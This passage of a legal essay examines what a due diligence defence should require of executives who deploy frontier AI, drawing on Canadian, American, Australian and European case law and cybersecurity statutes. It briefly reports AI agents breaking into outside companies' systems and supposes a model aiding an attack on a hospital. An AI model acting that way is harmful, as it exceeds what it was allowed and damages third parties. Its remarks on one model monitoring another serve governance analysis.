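# What a due diligence defence should require of executives who deploy frontier AI models

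## Personal liability and the due diligence defence

A due diligence defence lets an accused person escape liability by proving that they took all reasonable care. It applies mostly to offences against public health and safety, such as polluting a river or selling impure food, where people can cause harm without meaning to. Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The executives who run the companies that build them decide on their deployment, which includes both release to customers and use inside the company. If such a decision leads to serious harm for which an executive could be held personally liable, what should the executive have to prove to escape liability?

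In the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems, two American senators introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of such agents criminally and civilly liable (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The economist Dean Baker also wanted the managers to face prosecution and jail, and called criminal liability the simplest way to regulate AI (Baker, 2026, *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable*).

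Giorgos Tsetis co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements, and led it for almost a decade, knowing that he would be held legally responsible if the product hurt anyone. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, a commentary in *Fortune*, Tsetis (2026) argued that this personal liability changed how he ran the company. His staff had a checklist of what to test, but his liability made him worry about whatever it left out, so he made sure he heard bad news early and was more willing to say no when money was at stake. He wrote that AI executives face no comparable liability and that a fine on the company is just another cost. He wanted leaders held personally accountable if they release a model despite knowing of serious risks, underfund their safety teams or ignore their warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He left it to others to decide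 whether that liability should be civil or criminal.

Tsetis, who invests in AI companies including Anthropic and xAI, expects personal accountability to earn the industry the same trust it earned his supplements. His evidence is one founder's account of one company. The main concern about personal liability is that executives who could lose their own money or go to prison will hold back useful products that a careful company ought to release.

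### Companies and the people who run them

A company is a legal person that owns property and pays fines from its own funds. When a court holds it liable, the chief executive may lose a bonus or a job but owes nothing. Personal liability falls on a named individual, who may have to pay from savings, give up running companies or, for some crimes, go to prison. In practice, the company often pays through indemnification, which means covering legal costs, settlements or penalties that its directors or officers would otherwise bear. Directors' and officers' insurance, which the company usually buys, covers many of the same costs. An executive who is held personally liable may therefore pay little.

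A director is a member of the board, which oversees the company. An officer is a senior executive, such as a chief executive or head of security, with authority over all or part of it. One person can be both, and some safety statutes define "officer" to include directors. The bylaws of Acme Markets, an American grocery chain, were typical in giving the chief executive "general and active supervision of the affairs, business, offices and employees", subject to the board. The distinction matters because reasonable care depends on position. An officer may be able to stop a release the same day, while a director can demand the test results and help to replace an officer who won't produce them.

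A company's offence does not automatically make its directors guilty. A survey by the law firm Allens, published by the Australian Institute of Company Directors, found the same three frameworks in Australia and in the countries it compared: direct, accessorial and deemed liability. Direct liability comes from a duty the director personally owes. Accessorial liability requires proof that the director took part in the company's wrong. Deemed liability treats the company's offence as the director's own, and this is where a director most needs a defence. Herzberg and Anderson, in *Stepping Stones*, describe a further route in Australian civil law, in which the regulator first showed that the company had broken the law, then argued that the directors had breached their own duty of care by exposing the company to prosecution, liability or a ruined reputation.

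Bright Law's *Directors’ personal liability principles* sets out some conditions that Australian governments agreed on for extending liability from a company to its directors. There must be compelling public policy reasons, such as the potential for significant public harm. Punishing the company alone must be unlikely to secure compliance. The director must also have been able to influence the company's conduct, and there must have been steps available that a reasonable director might have taken.

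In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, the corporate law scholar Martin Petrin (2026) doubts that personal fault will matter much in AI cases. He argues that as AI systems act with less human involvement, courts will find it harder to trace a harm to any one person's wrongdoing, and that they should hold the company itself to an objective standard of care. Managers would become stewards who keep proper systems and controls in place. Personal liability would have a smaller role, but managers could still neglect those controls, and a due diligence defence tests whether they did.

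### Three classes of offence

In 1970 the city of Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, hired a contractor to dispose of its refuse. The contractor filled in some springs beside Cannon Creek and piled garbage on top, to within twenty feet of the water, causing pollution. A court convicted the contractor. Prosecutors also charged the city, which had taken no part in the dumping, under a statute against discharging polluting material or causing or permitting its discharge. Lower courts disagreed about whether the prosecution had to prove a guilty mind. The Supreme Court of Canada settled the question in *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978) by recognising three classes of offence, where lawyers had mostly seen two.

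If a corroded valve lets solvent leak from a factory into a river, prosecutors might charge the chief executive with permitting the leak.

Suppose first that the offence requires a guilty mind, or *mens rea*. The prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the executive intended the leak, knew of it or was reckless about it. Proof of wilful blindness is also enough. An executive who was merely careless, and never asked about the valves when any prudent executive would have, is not guilty.

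Under strict liability, the prosecutor has to prove only the prohibited act, in this case that solvent reached the river from an operation the executive could and should have controlled. The court then convicts unless the executive proves that she took all reasonable steps to prevent the leak, or that she reasonably believed in facts that would have made her conduct innocent. Such a belief might be reasonable if a competent inspector had wrongly certified the valve as sound the week before.

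Under absolute liability, proof of the act is enough to convict an executive. Her inspection reports may lower the fine, but they can't prevent the conviction.

Many American and English writers say "strict liability" where the Canadian court says "absolute". In the Canadian usage, a strict liability offence allows a due diligence defence. Public welfare offences in Canada are strict liability offences unless the legislature uses a word such as "knowingly" or makes clear that guilt follows from the act alone.

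Justice Dickson, who wrote the judgment, considered two arguments for absolute liability: that people take more precautions when no excuse will help them, and that courts could not cope if prosecutors had to prove fault in every petty case. He answered that someone who already takes every reasonable precaution has no reason to add more if that care is no defence. He added that courts hear evidence of care at sentencing anyway, so they save little time by refusing to hear it earlier. He also observed that nobody had shown that absolute liability raises the standard of care. He cited no data for the opposite view either, and his case rests on logic and on the injustice of punishing the blameless.

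The offence Dickson left in place is close to negligence, except that the accused has to prove they were not negligent. Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same position. For an employer whose worker commits the prohibited act, Dickson divided reasonable care into two parts: establishing a proper system to prevent the offence, and taking reasonable steps to make sure that the system works. A manual that nobody follows is therefore not enough. The care must also be the accused's own. A company's defence depends on what its directing minds did, and by the same reasoning an executive who is charged could not simply rely on the company's good record. The city had offered no evidence to support a due diligence defence, and the trial judge had not considered whether one was available, so the court ordered a new trial. Hiring a contractor was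 not a defence in itself, because the city could control the contractor's work.

### Who has to prove what

Dickson put the burden of proving reasonable care on the accused because the accused is usually the only one who knows what precautions it took, particularly when it is a large and complex corporation. The prosecutor must still prove the prohibited act beyond reasonable doubt. The accused must then show that it more likely than not took reasonable care, a standard called the balance of probabilities.

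American food law works differently. John Park was chief executive of Acme Markets, which had 874 shops and about 36,000 employees. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found similar conditions in Baltimore, and when they returned in March 1972 they still found contaminated food. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and said he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates. A jury convicted him on all five counts, and the court fined him $50 for each.

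In *United States v. Park* (1975), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court let Park's conviction stand. It held that executives with the relevant authority have a positive duty to seek out and remedy violations and, above all, to put measures in place that prevent them. The government need not prove that they knew of the violation. Executives can raise the defence that they were powerless to prevent it if they offer some evidence, but the government must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, including that they had the power to act. Three dissenting justices agreed with most of this but objected to the jury instructions. They thought the trial judge had told jurors little more than to convict Park if they found him responsible, without saying what he ought to have done.

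A presumption of reasonable care favours the executive more openly. Guerdon Associates' *Director criminal liability reforms provide some good news* explains that, under one type of director liability in Australia after reforms in 2012, a director is presumed to have taken reasonable steps to prevent the company's offence unless the prosecution proves otherwise. The prosecution also bears the burden under a positive duty, but a legislature that creates such a duty can specify the steps and punish a lapse before anything leaks, whereas the Australian presumption applies to a charge that follows from an offence by the company. Business and legal bodies had pressed for such changes. The Parliament of Australia heard objections from the Law Council and the AICD to a tax law that deemed directors guilty of the company's offence unless they proved otherwise. In New South Wales, MinterEllison's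 *NSW protecting your position* found that fewer than ten of the sixty or so statutes the reformers had left unamended still reversed the usual burden.

The burden of proof can change the outcome of a case even when the facts are the same. Suppose, for illustration, that after hearing all the evidence a judge thinks it 70 per cent likely that the executive neglected the valve inspections. Under a due diligence defence she loses, because she had to show that care was more likely than neglect. Under a positive duty or a presumption she should win in a criminal court, because a 30 per cent chance that she did her job is more than enough for reasonable doubt.

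| Rule | Who proves what | If the file is empty | What the executive needs on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due diligence defence | The executive proves reasonable care | The executive probably loses | Dated proof of the system, of checks that it worked and of her response to each warning |
| Positive duty | The prosecutor proves that she failed to take reasonable steps | The prosecutor may have no case, unless the duty includes keeping records | Proof of each step that the duty requires |
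| Presumption of reasonable care | The prosecutor proves neglect, against a starting assumption of care | The executive probably wins | Enough to answer evidence of neglect |

So a due diligence defence gives executives a reason to create and keep records, and to make sure they can still access them after leaving the company that owns them. The other two rules can give executives a reason to write less down. Park's correspondence helped to convict him because the Philadelphia letter showed he had notice that delegation was failing, and largely the same people were responsible for sanitation in Baltimore.

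Corporate law's business judgment rule is easy to confuse with these presumptions. Under the rule, courts presume that directors who made an informed decision, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, acted properly, even if the decision turned out badly. The rule protects directors from suits over their business decisions, but it is not a defence to a charge such as polluting a river.

### The failure that the defence answers

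A due diligence defence concerns efforts to prevent a particular harm, which was pollution in the city's case and food exposed to rats in Park's. The law has not settled what the equivalent harm is for frontier AI. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) argues that no existing crime squarely fits an AI agent that hacks another company, because the agent is not a legal person and the usual rules of corporate crime require a human being with a guilty mind. He proposes a new offence for companies, under which the prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed it. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe rejects a version without this defence because it would convict careful laboratories as well as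 negligent ones and deter valuable work.

His offence applies only to the company. A legislature that wanted to hold executives liable would also have to define which failure on their part is an offence, and that choice would determine how much they must prove in their defence. If the offence is failing to prevent serious harm, an executive has to account for all the precautions within her control, from testing to monitoring. If it is deploying a model without a required test, she only has to show that she had good grounds to believe her staff had run the test.

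Tsetis's list mixes failures that belong to different classes of offence. Hiding problems from regulators is a guilty-mind offence, and proof of care hardly helps someone who did it. Releasing a model despite known risks is harder to treat this way, because developers know of serious risks in nearly every frontier model. Slabe points out that, according to the safety frameworks developers have written for themselves, their models are getting close to the point where they could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. An offence based on knowledge alone would catch executives who ordered tests and read the results, but miss those who never looked. Underfunding safety teams and ignoring warnings fit strict liability better. The prosecutor would prove the harm, and the executive would have to justify the budget and produce her reply to the warning.

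## What Delaware law requires of boards and officers

Delaware judges have spent thirty years working out what directors must do to learn of dangers and how they must respond. Two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated in Delaware, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026), and the state's law governs the duties of their directors and officers wherever the companies do business. One of those duties, the Caremark duty, is to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's central legal and safety risks. It is a civil duty, so breaching it does not lead to prison. A director does not need a due diligence defence either, because plaintiffs must prove that she acted in bad faith, meaning that she knowingly failed to do her duty.

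### From Caremark to McDonald's

The duty takes its name from Caremark International, a health care company that paid about $250 million after a federal investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Caremark had an ethics guide, an internal audit plan and staff training, and its directors had no clear warning that employees were breaking the law. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement under which the directors paid nothing, because he thought the claim against them was weak. But he wrote that directors must try to make sure the company has a system for reporting such violations to them, and that only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show a lack of good faith.

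The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. Its directors had a compliance officer, a compliance department and regular reports, but no warning that the system was failing. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit against them. It said directors can be liable if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", or if they have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by disregarding a red flag (a warning that reaches them and calls for a response).

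Either way, liability requires that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Vice Chancellor Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, explained that gross negligence is not enough, although Delaware corporate law treats it as akin to recklessness. A director who badly misjudges a safety report has been careless, but one who stops opening the reports to avoid knowing what they say may have acted in bad faith.

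Shareholders rarely got past this test until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a suit over a listeria outbreak in Blue Bell ice cream that killed three people. Blue Bell's managers had test results and inspectors' reports. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss food safety and no process for managers to report what they knew. A lower court dismissed the suit, but Chief Justice Leo Strine revived it. *Stockholder Suit Against Blue Bell Revived* (Pusey, 2019) reports that he did so because the alleged facts suggested that the board lacked "any system to monitor Blue Bell's food safety performance". Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors could not leave it entirely to managers.

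In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery let a shareholder suit go ahead against Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. The board had an audit committee, but it dealt mainly with financial risk. According to the complaint, no committee was responsible for airplane safety, the board did not regularly discuss it, and the directors accepted management's assurances after the first crash. The case settled for $237.5 million. Boeing also agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety and to keep at least three directors with relevant expertise.

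A committee that exists mainly on paper may not protect a board. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* cites *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), in which the audit committee of Kandi, a maker of electric vehicle parts, failed to act on years of warnings from auditors about irregular transactions. The court refused to treat the formal structures of oversight as a safe harbour.

*McDonald's* (2023) confirmed that officers owe the duty of oversight too. David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, had authority over how it handled harassment complaints. He allegedly ignored signs of widespread harassment and harassed employees himself. The court held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information within their area and report red flags upward. At an AI company, that would cover a head of security or of safety testing. A chief executive's area is the whole company.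 According to Bloomberg Law, the court later dismissed the shareholders' case because the board had tried to fix the company's culture.

### Breaches of law and business risks

In 2020 SolarWinds, which sells network management software, discovered that attackers had tampered with one of its updates and used it to enter the networks of thousands of customers, including federal agencies. Shareholders sued the directors, separately from the Securities and Exchange Commission's later case against the company. Two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity but allegedly did not report on it to the full board for roughly two years before the discovery.

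The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2022, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed. The shareholders had not identified a law that the directors had knowingly let the company break. The judge reasoned that, without such a law, how much effort to put into keeping criminals out is a business decision, and poor reporting by a committee is not bad faith. He could imagine an extreme case in which directors might be liable for ignoring a business risk, but no Delaware court had yet found one.

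Directors who know that their factory is skipping monthly valve inspections required by regulation have no discretion to let that continue. If no rule applies and they decide that a yearly inspection is enough, judges presume that they acted in good faith, even after a valve bursts. Zurn quoted an earlier ruling on the difference: "Business risks are shades of gray; legal compliance risks are black and white." This is a problem for new technologies, because a danger that lawmakers have not yet regulated tends to count as a business risk, however many people it could hurt. Blue Bell and Boeing, by contrast, both worked under detailed safety regulation.

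Shareholders sued Boeing's directors again after a panel blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet in January 2024. Workers had removed four bolts to make a repair, made no record of the removal, and never put the bolts back. This time the board had received many reports. It discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The shareholders filled ninety-five pages with extracts from those reports and called nearly every one a red flag.

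Zurn dismissed the suit in August 2026. She required a red flag to reveal a breach of law or a coming disaster so clearly that ignoring it implied knowing neglect. The directors also had to have seen the flag, and the danger it revealed had to resemble the one that caused the harm. Most of the reports showed only what she called yellow flags, such as an inexperienced workforce and late parts from suppliers.

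Two details of the Boeing case show how much Delaware law leaves out. Boeing's staff had been certifying manufacturing steps incorrectly. In 2023 managers told the directors that the problem had held steady since 2021 and that their efforts had not yet meaningfully improved it. Zurn saw no red flag, because managers were still working on it. The directors also knew that the Federal Aviation Administration had sent Boeing formal compliance notices. The shareholders said the notices concerned missing records of removed parts, which was close to what went wrong with the panel, but they could not show that the directors knew this. A director trying to prove due diligence would have to explain why she hadn't asked what the notices were about.

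Lawyers for companies welcomed the ruling. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) said it should reassure companies that set ambitious targets after assessing the risks and then monitor them rigorously. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, made a broader claim in its title. But the ruling applies a test that was already narrow, and a board with the arrangements Boeing had before the crashes would still risk liability.

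### Who can sue and what they can see

Directors and officers owe the duty to the company, so the claim belongs to the company. Shareholders can bring it on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, but they must first ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile, usually because at least half of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. If the shareholders win or settle, the money goes to the company. The passengers on the plane and the families of people who ate the ice cream can't bring the claim and receive none of the money, so they have to rely on some other law.

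This arrangement can protect an officer whose conduct nobody has examined. The 2026 Boeing suit also named thirteen officers, but Zurn did not decide whether they had neglected their duties, because the shareholders had failed to show that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue them.

When a company fails, its creditors' representative may take over its oversight claims. *Rare Del. Oversight Ruling Sends Governance Wake-Up Call* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2025) describes a ruling that let the administrator of a bankruptcy plan directly pursue former directors of the drug maker Teligent. The oversight claims against directors and officers survived, but a separate claim of carelessness did not, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*.

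Carelessness claims fail so often partly because Delaware lets a company's charter excuse its directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Most large companies have such a clause. The clause can't excuse disloyalty or bad faith, and since *Stone* judges have treated a knowing failure of oversight as disloyalty. Since 2022 a charter can protect senior officers from carelessness claims too, except those brought on the company's behalf.

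To plead bad faith, shareholders need to know what the directors knew. Section 220 of Delaware's corporate statute lets them inspect company records for a proper purpose. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) notes that plaintiffs still build oversight claims this way. The legislature narrowed the right in 2025, which Bloomberg Law describes as a direct response to the growing number of such claims. Shareholders can now get mainly formal material, such as minutes and board papers, and must show a compelling need for anything more.

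The same legislation rewrote Section 144, which protects certain deals in which directors or controlling shareholders have a conflict of interest. It faced a constitutional challenge in the Delaware Supreme Court in early 2026, but Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026) reports that the Court of Chancery has since applied it. Neither change altered the test for bad faith. The limit on records matters more for AI companies, where a researcher may warn of a danger in an internal message that never gets into the board's papers.

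### Two trials without a winner

On 16 July 2025 Meta's shareholders became the first to take a public company's directors to trial on an oversight claim. Meta, then called Facebook, had paid a $5 billion fine after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica acquired data on millions of its users. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Trial on Privacy Scandal Features Tech, Politics A-List*, the shareholders alleged that the directors had overpaid to protect the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, from personal liability. They wanted the defendants to repay $8 billion. The defendants blamed Cambridge Analytica's deceit and said that Facebook had since invested more than $8 billion in privacy.

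The parties settled at the start of the second day of trial, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify (DLA Piper, 2025). The court approved the $190 million settlement in 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval*, 2026). After the settlement, there was still no case in which a shareholder had won on a theory of total oversight failure.

Yehonatan Shiman argued on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in September 2026, in a piece that opens with the Meta trial, that Caremark has become "oversized". The range of suits gives that view some support. Since *Marchand*, judges have let shareholder suits proceed over opioid shipments, data privacy and sexual misconduct, and the opioid case, against the drug distributor Cencora, settled for $111 million. But no director has yet lost a Caremark case at trial, and the doctrine seems large mainly because companies pay to settle rather than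 risk a judge's ruling.

The Blue Bell shareholder lawsuit, which went to trial from February to March 2026, may supply an answer. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026) reported testimony that the company found possible listeria in 2011, but its chief executive, Paul Kruse, stopped further testing and sent the products out for sale. At a hearing in August, the judge doubted the defence that managers saw no link between high bacteria counts and listeria, because they had begun testing for pathogens after a customer complained about those counts. Current and former officials testified that the board met more often than most. The plaintiff puts the company's loss at $346 million, and KWHI's *Judge Challenges Blue Bell’s Defense in Shareholder Lawsuit* (2026) noted that directors and officers could be personally liable. Kruse had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour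 and paid a fine before the Delaware trial began.

### Applying the test to a frontier developer

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by mid-May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Delaware law would cover most of the likely defendants. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are Delaware public benefit corporations, while Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, are ordinary Delaware corporations. Elon Musk, however, incorporated xAI in Nevada.

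The directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and the public benefit named in its charter. This gives a board a legal justification for delaying a profitable model for safety reasons. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, so the public can't use this duty to challenge a board that releases the model anyway.

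The Stanford article argues that safety statutes strengthen an oversight claim against a developer. It concerns AI systems that modify the mechanisms by which they improve themselves, with little human review. Safety and control are plausibly mission critical to a company that depends on such systems, though no court has said so. A claim that rested on this alone might fail, as the SolarWinds shareholders' claim did. California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, makes part of the subject a matter of legal compliance, and the article advises company lawyers to present it to the board that way. The article accepts that breaking the California law would not by itself prove bad faith.

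The article seems right about the statute's effect, but it is less convincing when it treats a choice to save money on monitoring as deliberate and therefore easier to call bad faith. Directors often make deliberate choices about cost, and judges defer to them unless a law requires the spending. The article also says that a board has a governance problem if its lawyers never mentioned SB 53, but a bad-faith problem if it heard the advice and ignored it. That distinction gives directors a reason to prefer that their lawyers not raise the subject. *Marchand* partly addresses this, since a board can't escape liability by having no reporting system at all, but a board with a decent system that happened to miss SB 53 would probably be safe.

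Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, examines companies whose boards rely on AI to detect problems. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he argues that AI changes the evidence of good faith but not the legal standard. Directors can't have consciously ignored a danger that their monitoring model missed, but they may have ignored signs that the model was failing. Matera's *Algorithmic Oversight* gives examples of such signs, including declining performance and whistleblower reports of trouble that the software never detected. Officers usually work more closely with these systems than directors do, and he expects them to pass credible warnings upward. A developer that uses one model to monitor another would have to record how often the monitor fails and who learned of the failures.

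Suppose criminals shut down a hospital's computers with help from a developer's model, and the developer pays a large settlement. A shareholder suit over that settlement would often end differently from a case in which an executive had to prove due diligence.

| What happened before release | Delaware oversight claim | Due diligence defence |
|---|---|---|
| The board never arranged to receive safety test results | Could go ahead, as in *Marchand* | Fails |
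| The board read that a safeguard kept failing while managers worked on it | Probably fails, as in the 2026 Boeing case | The executive must show why release was still reasonable |
| An officer knew that staff were skipping a test required by law, and told nobody | Strong on the facts, but shareholders must first get past the board | Fails |
| Nobody ran a cheap test that other developers ran and no law required | Probably fails, as in the SolarWinds case | Succeeds only if a careful executive would also have skipped it |

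### Why good faith is only a floor

An executive who fails the Delaware test has almost certainly failed to take reasonable care, but passing it is much weaker evidence of care. In *Sault Ste. Marie*, Justice Dickson asked for a proper system and reasonable steps to make sure it worked. Delaware directors need only try to set up a system and then monitor it. If it works badly, they are not liable unless they knew they were neglecting their duty.

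Under this duty, harm is also measured by what it costs the company. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which examines companies that adopt AI, explains that on a strict view of shareholder primacy, employees must rely on contracts and regulation outside company law for protection. Strangers harmed by a model must also look outside company law. In the Blue Bell suit, three deaths matter because the outbreak cost the company $346 million, by the plaintiff's estimate. If a developer's model did terrible damage but the developer did not have to pay for it, shareholders would have little to recover.

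Delaware judges have good reasons to defer to directors in disputes with shareholders. Shareholders choose their investments, can spread their money across many companies and often want directors to take risks. The patients in the hospital made no such choice and have no share in the profits, so judges have much less reason to defer to directors on patient safety.

One part of Zurn's reasoning does apply to a due diligence defence. She worried that if every frank report to a board became evidence against it, thorough reporting would be treated as proof of disloyalty rather than good practice. A due diligence defence could raise the same problem, because an executive who commissions more tests will have more bad results on file. The court should therefore count the testing in the executive's favour and ask what she did about the results.

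## What cybersecurity law requires of executives

The shareholders who sued SolarWinds' directors lost mainly because they could not name a law that the directors had knowingly let the company break. Legislatures and regulators have been writing cybersecurity laws that shareholders could cite in such a case, and some of these laws give executives duties of their own. A new Canadian statute combines personal penalties with a due diligence defence.

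### Canada's Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act

Canada's *Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act* (2026) received royal assent on 15 June. It covers the computer systems behind federally regulated services such as banking, telecommunications, nuclear energy and pipelines that cross provincial borders. Companies that the government designates will have 90 days to set up a cybersecurity programme for managing risks, protecting critical systems, detecting incidents and limiting the damage. They must then carry out the programme, review it every year and report incidents by a deadline of no more than 72 hours.

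None of this was in force on 21 June 2026, and the schedule that will list the designated classes of company was still blank. *An Act respecting cyber security, amending the Telecommunications Act* (2026), the wider statute that contains the Act, leaves the starting dates to the cabinet. The law firm BLG notes in its article *Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act* (2025), updated after assent, that future regulations will also define what a programme must contain.

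Under the Act, a regulator can impose a monetary penalty for a "violation", or prosecutors can take an "offence" to court, but the authorities can't do both for the same conduct. In either case, a director or officer is liable if she "directed, authorized, assented to, acquiesced in or participated in" the company's breach, even if nobody proceeds against the company.

The maximum penalty for an individual is $500,000 per violation, against $15 million for a company. Fasken's *Bill C‑8 Passes House Of Commons Following Substantive Amendments And Speaker’s Ruling* (2026) reports that Parliament halved the individual maximum from $1 million, so commentary from 2025 may give the older figure. Each day counts as a separate violation, so an officer who let a violation continue for thirty days could in theory owe $15 million. For the more serious offences, which include failing to set up the programme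 or carry it out, a court can imprison an individual for up to five years and set a fine of any size.

Due diligence is a defence to every violation and to every offence except disclosing confidential information and giving false information. Those two offences require the accused to have acted knowingly. To use the defence in a criminal prosecution, the accused must establish that she "exercised all due diligence" to prevent the offence.

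These are strict liability offences of the kind the Supreme Court of Canada described in *Sault Ste. Marie*. To convict a company of having no cybersecurity programme, prosecutors would still have to prove that it had none. In testimony on a predecessor bill, published by openparliament.ca, a witness explaining the plan to a parliamentary committee overstated the change by saying that the law would assume the offence had occurred and let the company prove otherwise.

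To convict an executive, prosecutors must also prove her part in the company's breach of the law. Suppose a pipeline company's programme promises a quarterly check of who can log in to its control systems, and staff stop doing the checks. The company has failed to carry out its programme, whether or not an attacker gets in. If the head of security knew and let the lapse continue, she acquiesced. She could still defend herself by showing that she had ordered the checks to resume, asked for the staff needed to do them and followed up when nothing happened.

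The chief executive, who never asked about the checks, may be safer than she is. BLG describes the directors and officers at risk as those who were complicit, and it is hard to acquiesce in something without knowing of it or choosing not to know. An executive who was merely incurious might therefore never need the defence, which is a serious weakness in a law meant to make executives pay attention.

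The duty to mitigate supplier risks creates a similar problem. A company must act on each risk as soon as it identifies it, so a company that looks harder takes on more work and more legal exposure. The due diligence defence should lessen this problem, because a company that finds forty suppliers with weak security and deals with the riskiest first has acted reasonably.

Companies must keep records of the steps they take under the programme and of every incident they report. Osler's *Canada's Bill C-8* (2026) concludes that the defence makes it important to document compliance efforts and let the board see them. Under the Act, an entry in the required records proves what it states against the person who made it and against the company, unless there is evidence to the contrary. No matching rule makes an entry proof in their favour, so an executive who wrote "access checks completed" may need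 other evidence that somebody did them.

### Europe's duty to approve and oversee

The European Union's NIS2 directive deals more directly with executives who don't ask about cybersecurity. It covers companies in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. Article 20, as reproduced in *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, requires member states to ensure that a company's management body approves its cybersecurity measures, oversees how staff carry them out and can be held liable if the company breaks the rules. Members of the management body must also take training, which Luxembourg's regulator, ILR, says they need in order to approve the measures.

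A director who must approve the plan can't defend herself by saying that nobody brought it to her. Article 21 lists what the plan must cover, including incident handling, backups, supplier security and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The plan must also include procedures for assessing whether the measures work.

The directive leaves the form of personal liability to national law, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out. For the most important companies, member states must also let authorities have a chief executive temporarily barred from managing the company. Authorities can do this only if other enforcement has failed, and the bar ends when the company fixes the problem.

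Germany published its law on 5 December 2025, more than a year after the EU's deadline. According to Schreiber (2026), it covers about 30,000 companies and gave them no transition period. Section 38 of the revised BSI Act, named after the federal cybersecurity agency, requires the managers who run a company to implement the prescribed measures and monitor them. If they culpably fail to do so and the company suffers a loss, they must compensate it under ordinary company law.

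As in Delaware, damages go to the company and not to customers whose power went out. In other ways the German rule is much stricter. Carelessness is enough for liability, whereas Delaware plaintiffs must show bad faith. And if managers of a German stock corporation dispute a claim of carelessness, they have to prove that they acted as prudent managers would. That amounts to a due diligence defence in a civil suit. The rule's practical weakness is that the company has to sue its own managers, usually through its supervisory board.

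Section 38 also requires managers to train regularly, which the government's explanatory notes treated as every three years. As reproduced in Cyberday's *38.3*, the section says managers must learn enough to recognise and assess risks and to judge how those risks affect the company's services. BSI's *Schulung für Geschäftsleitungen* (2026), the cybersecurity agency's guidance, also covers voluntary training at unregulated companies.

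A training certificate proves little beyond attendance. It may help the case against a manager more than her defence, because having taken the course, she will struggle to argue that she did not understand a warning in a report.

### New York's annual certificate

New York's Department of Financial Services regulates banks, insurers and other financial companies licensed in the state. Since 2017 its cybersecurity rule has required them to file a statement of compliance each year. Under amendments made in 2023, the company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must both sign the filing. By 15 April they must either certify that the company materially complied with the rule during the previous calendar year or acknowledge in writing that it did not. If it did not, they must identify each section the company failed to meet, describe the failure, and say when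 the company will fix it or confirm that it already has.

The certificate must rest on data and documents sufficient to demonstrate compliance. The company must keep them for five years, along with records of the systems that needed improvement and what it did about them. The regulator can ask to see all of this. A chief executive who signs without asking for the evidence takes a risk that she could avoid in an afternoon.

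The two executives certify compliance with fairly concrete requirements, including encryption, multi-factor authentication, yearly reviews of access rights and annual penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in. The security chief can approve an equally secure alternative to multi-factor authentication, but must do so in writing and review the decision at least once a year.

In 2022 the department fined EyeMed, a vision insurance company, $4.5 million after an attacker got into a shared mailbox that held years of customers' personal data. Nine employees had used the same login, and the company had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication, yet it had certified that it complied with the department's rule. The rule contains no separate penalty for the person who signs the certificate and no due diligence defence, although the department considers good faith and cooperation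 when it sets a penalty. An executive who knowingly files a false certificate could be prosecuted under the state's general criminal law.

### Sullivan, Brown and Drizly

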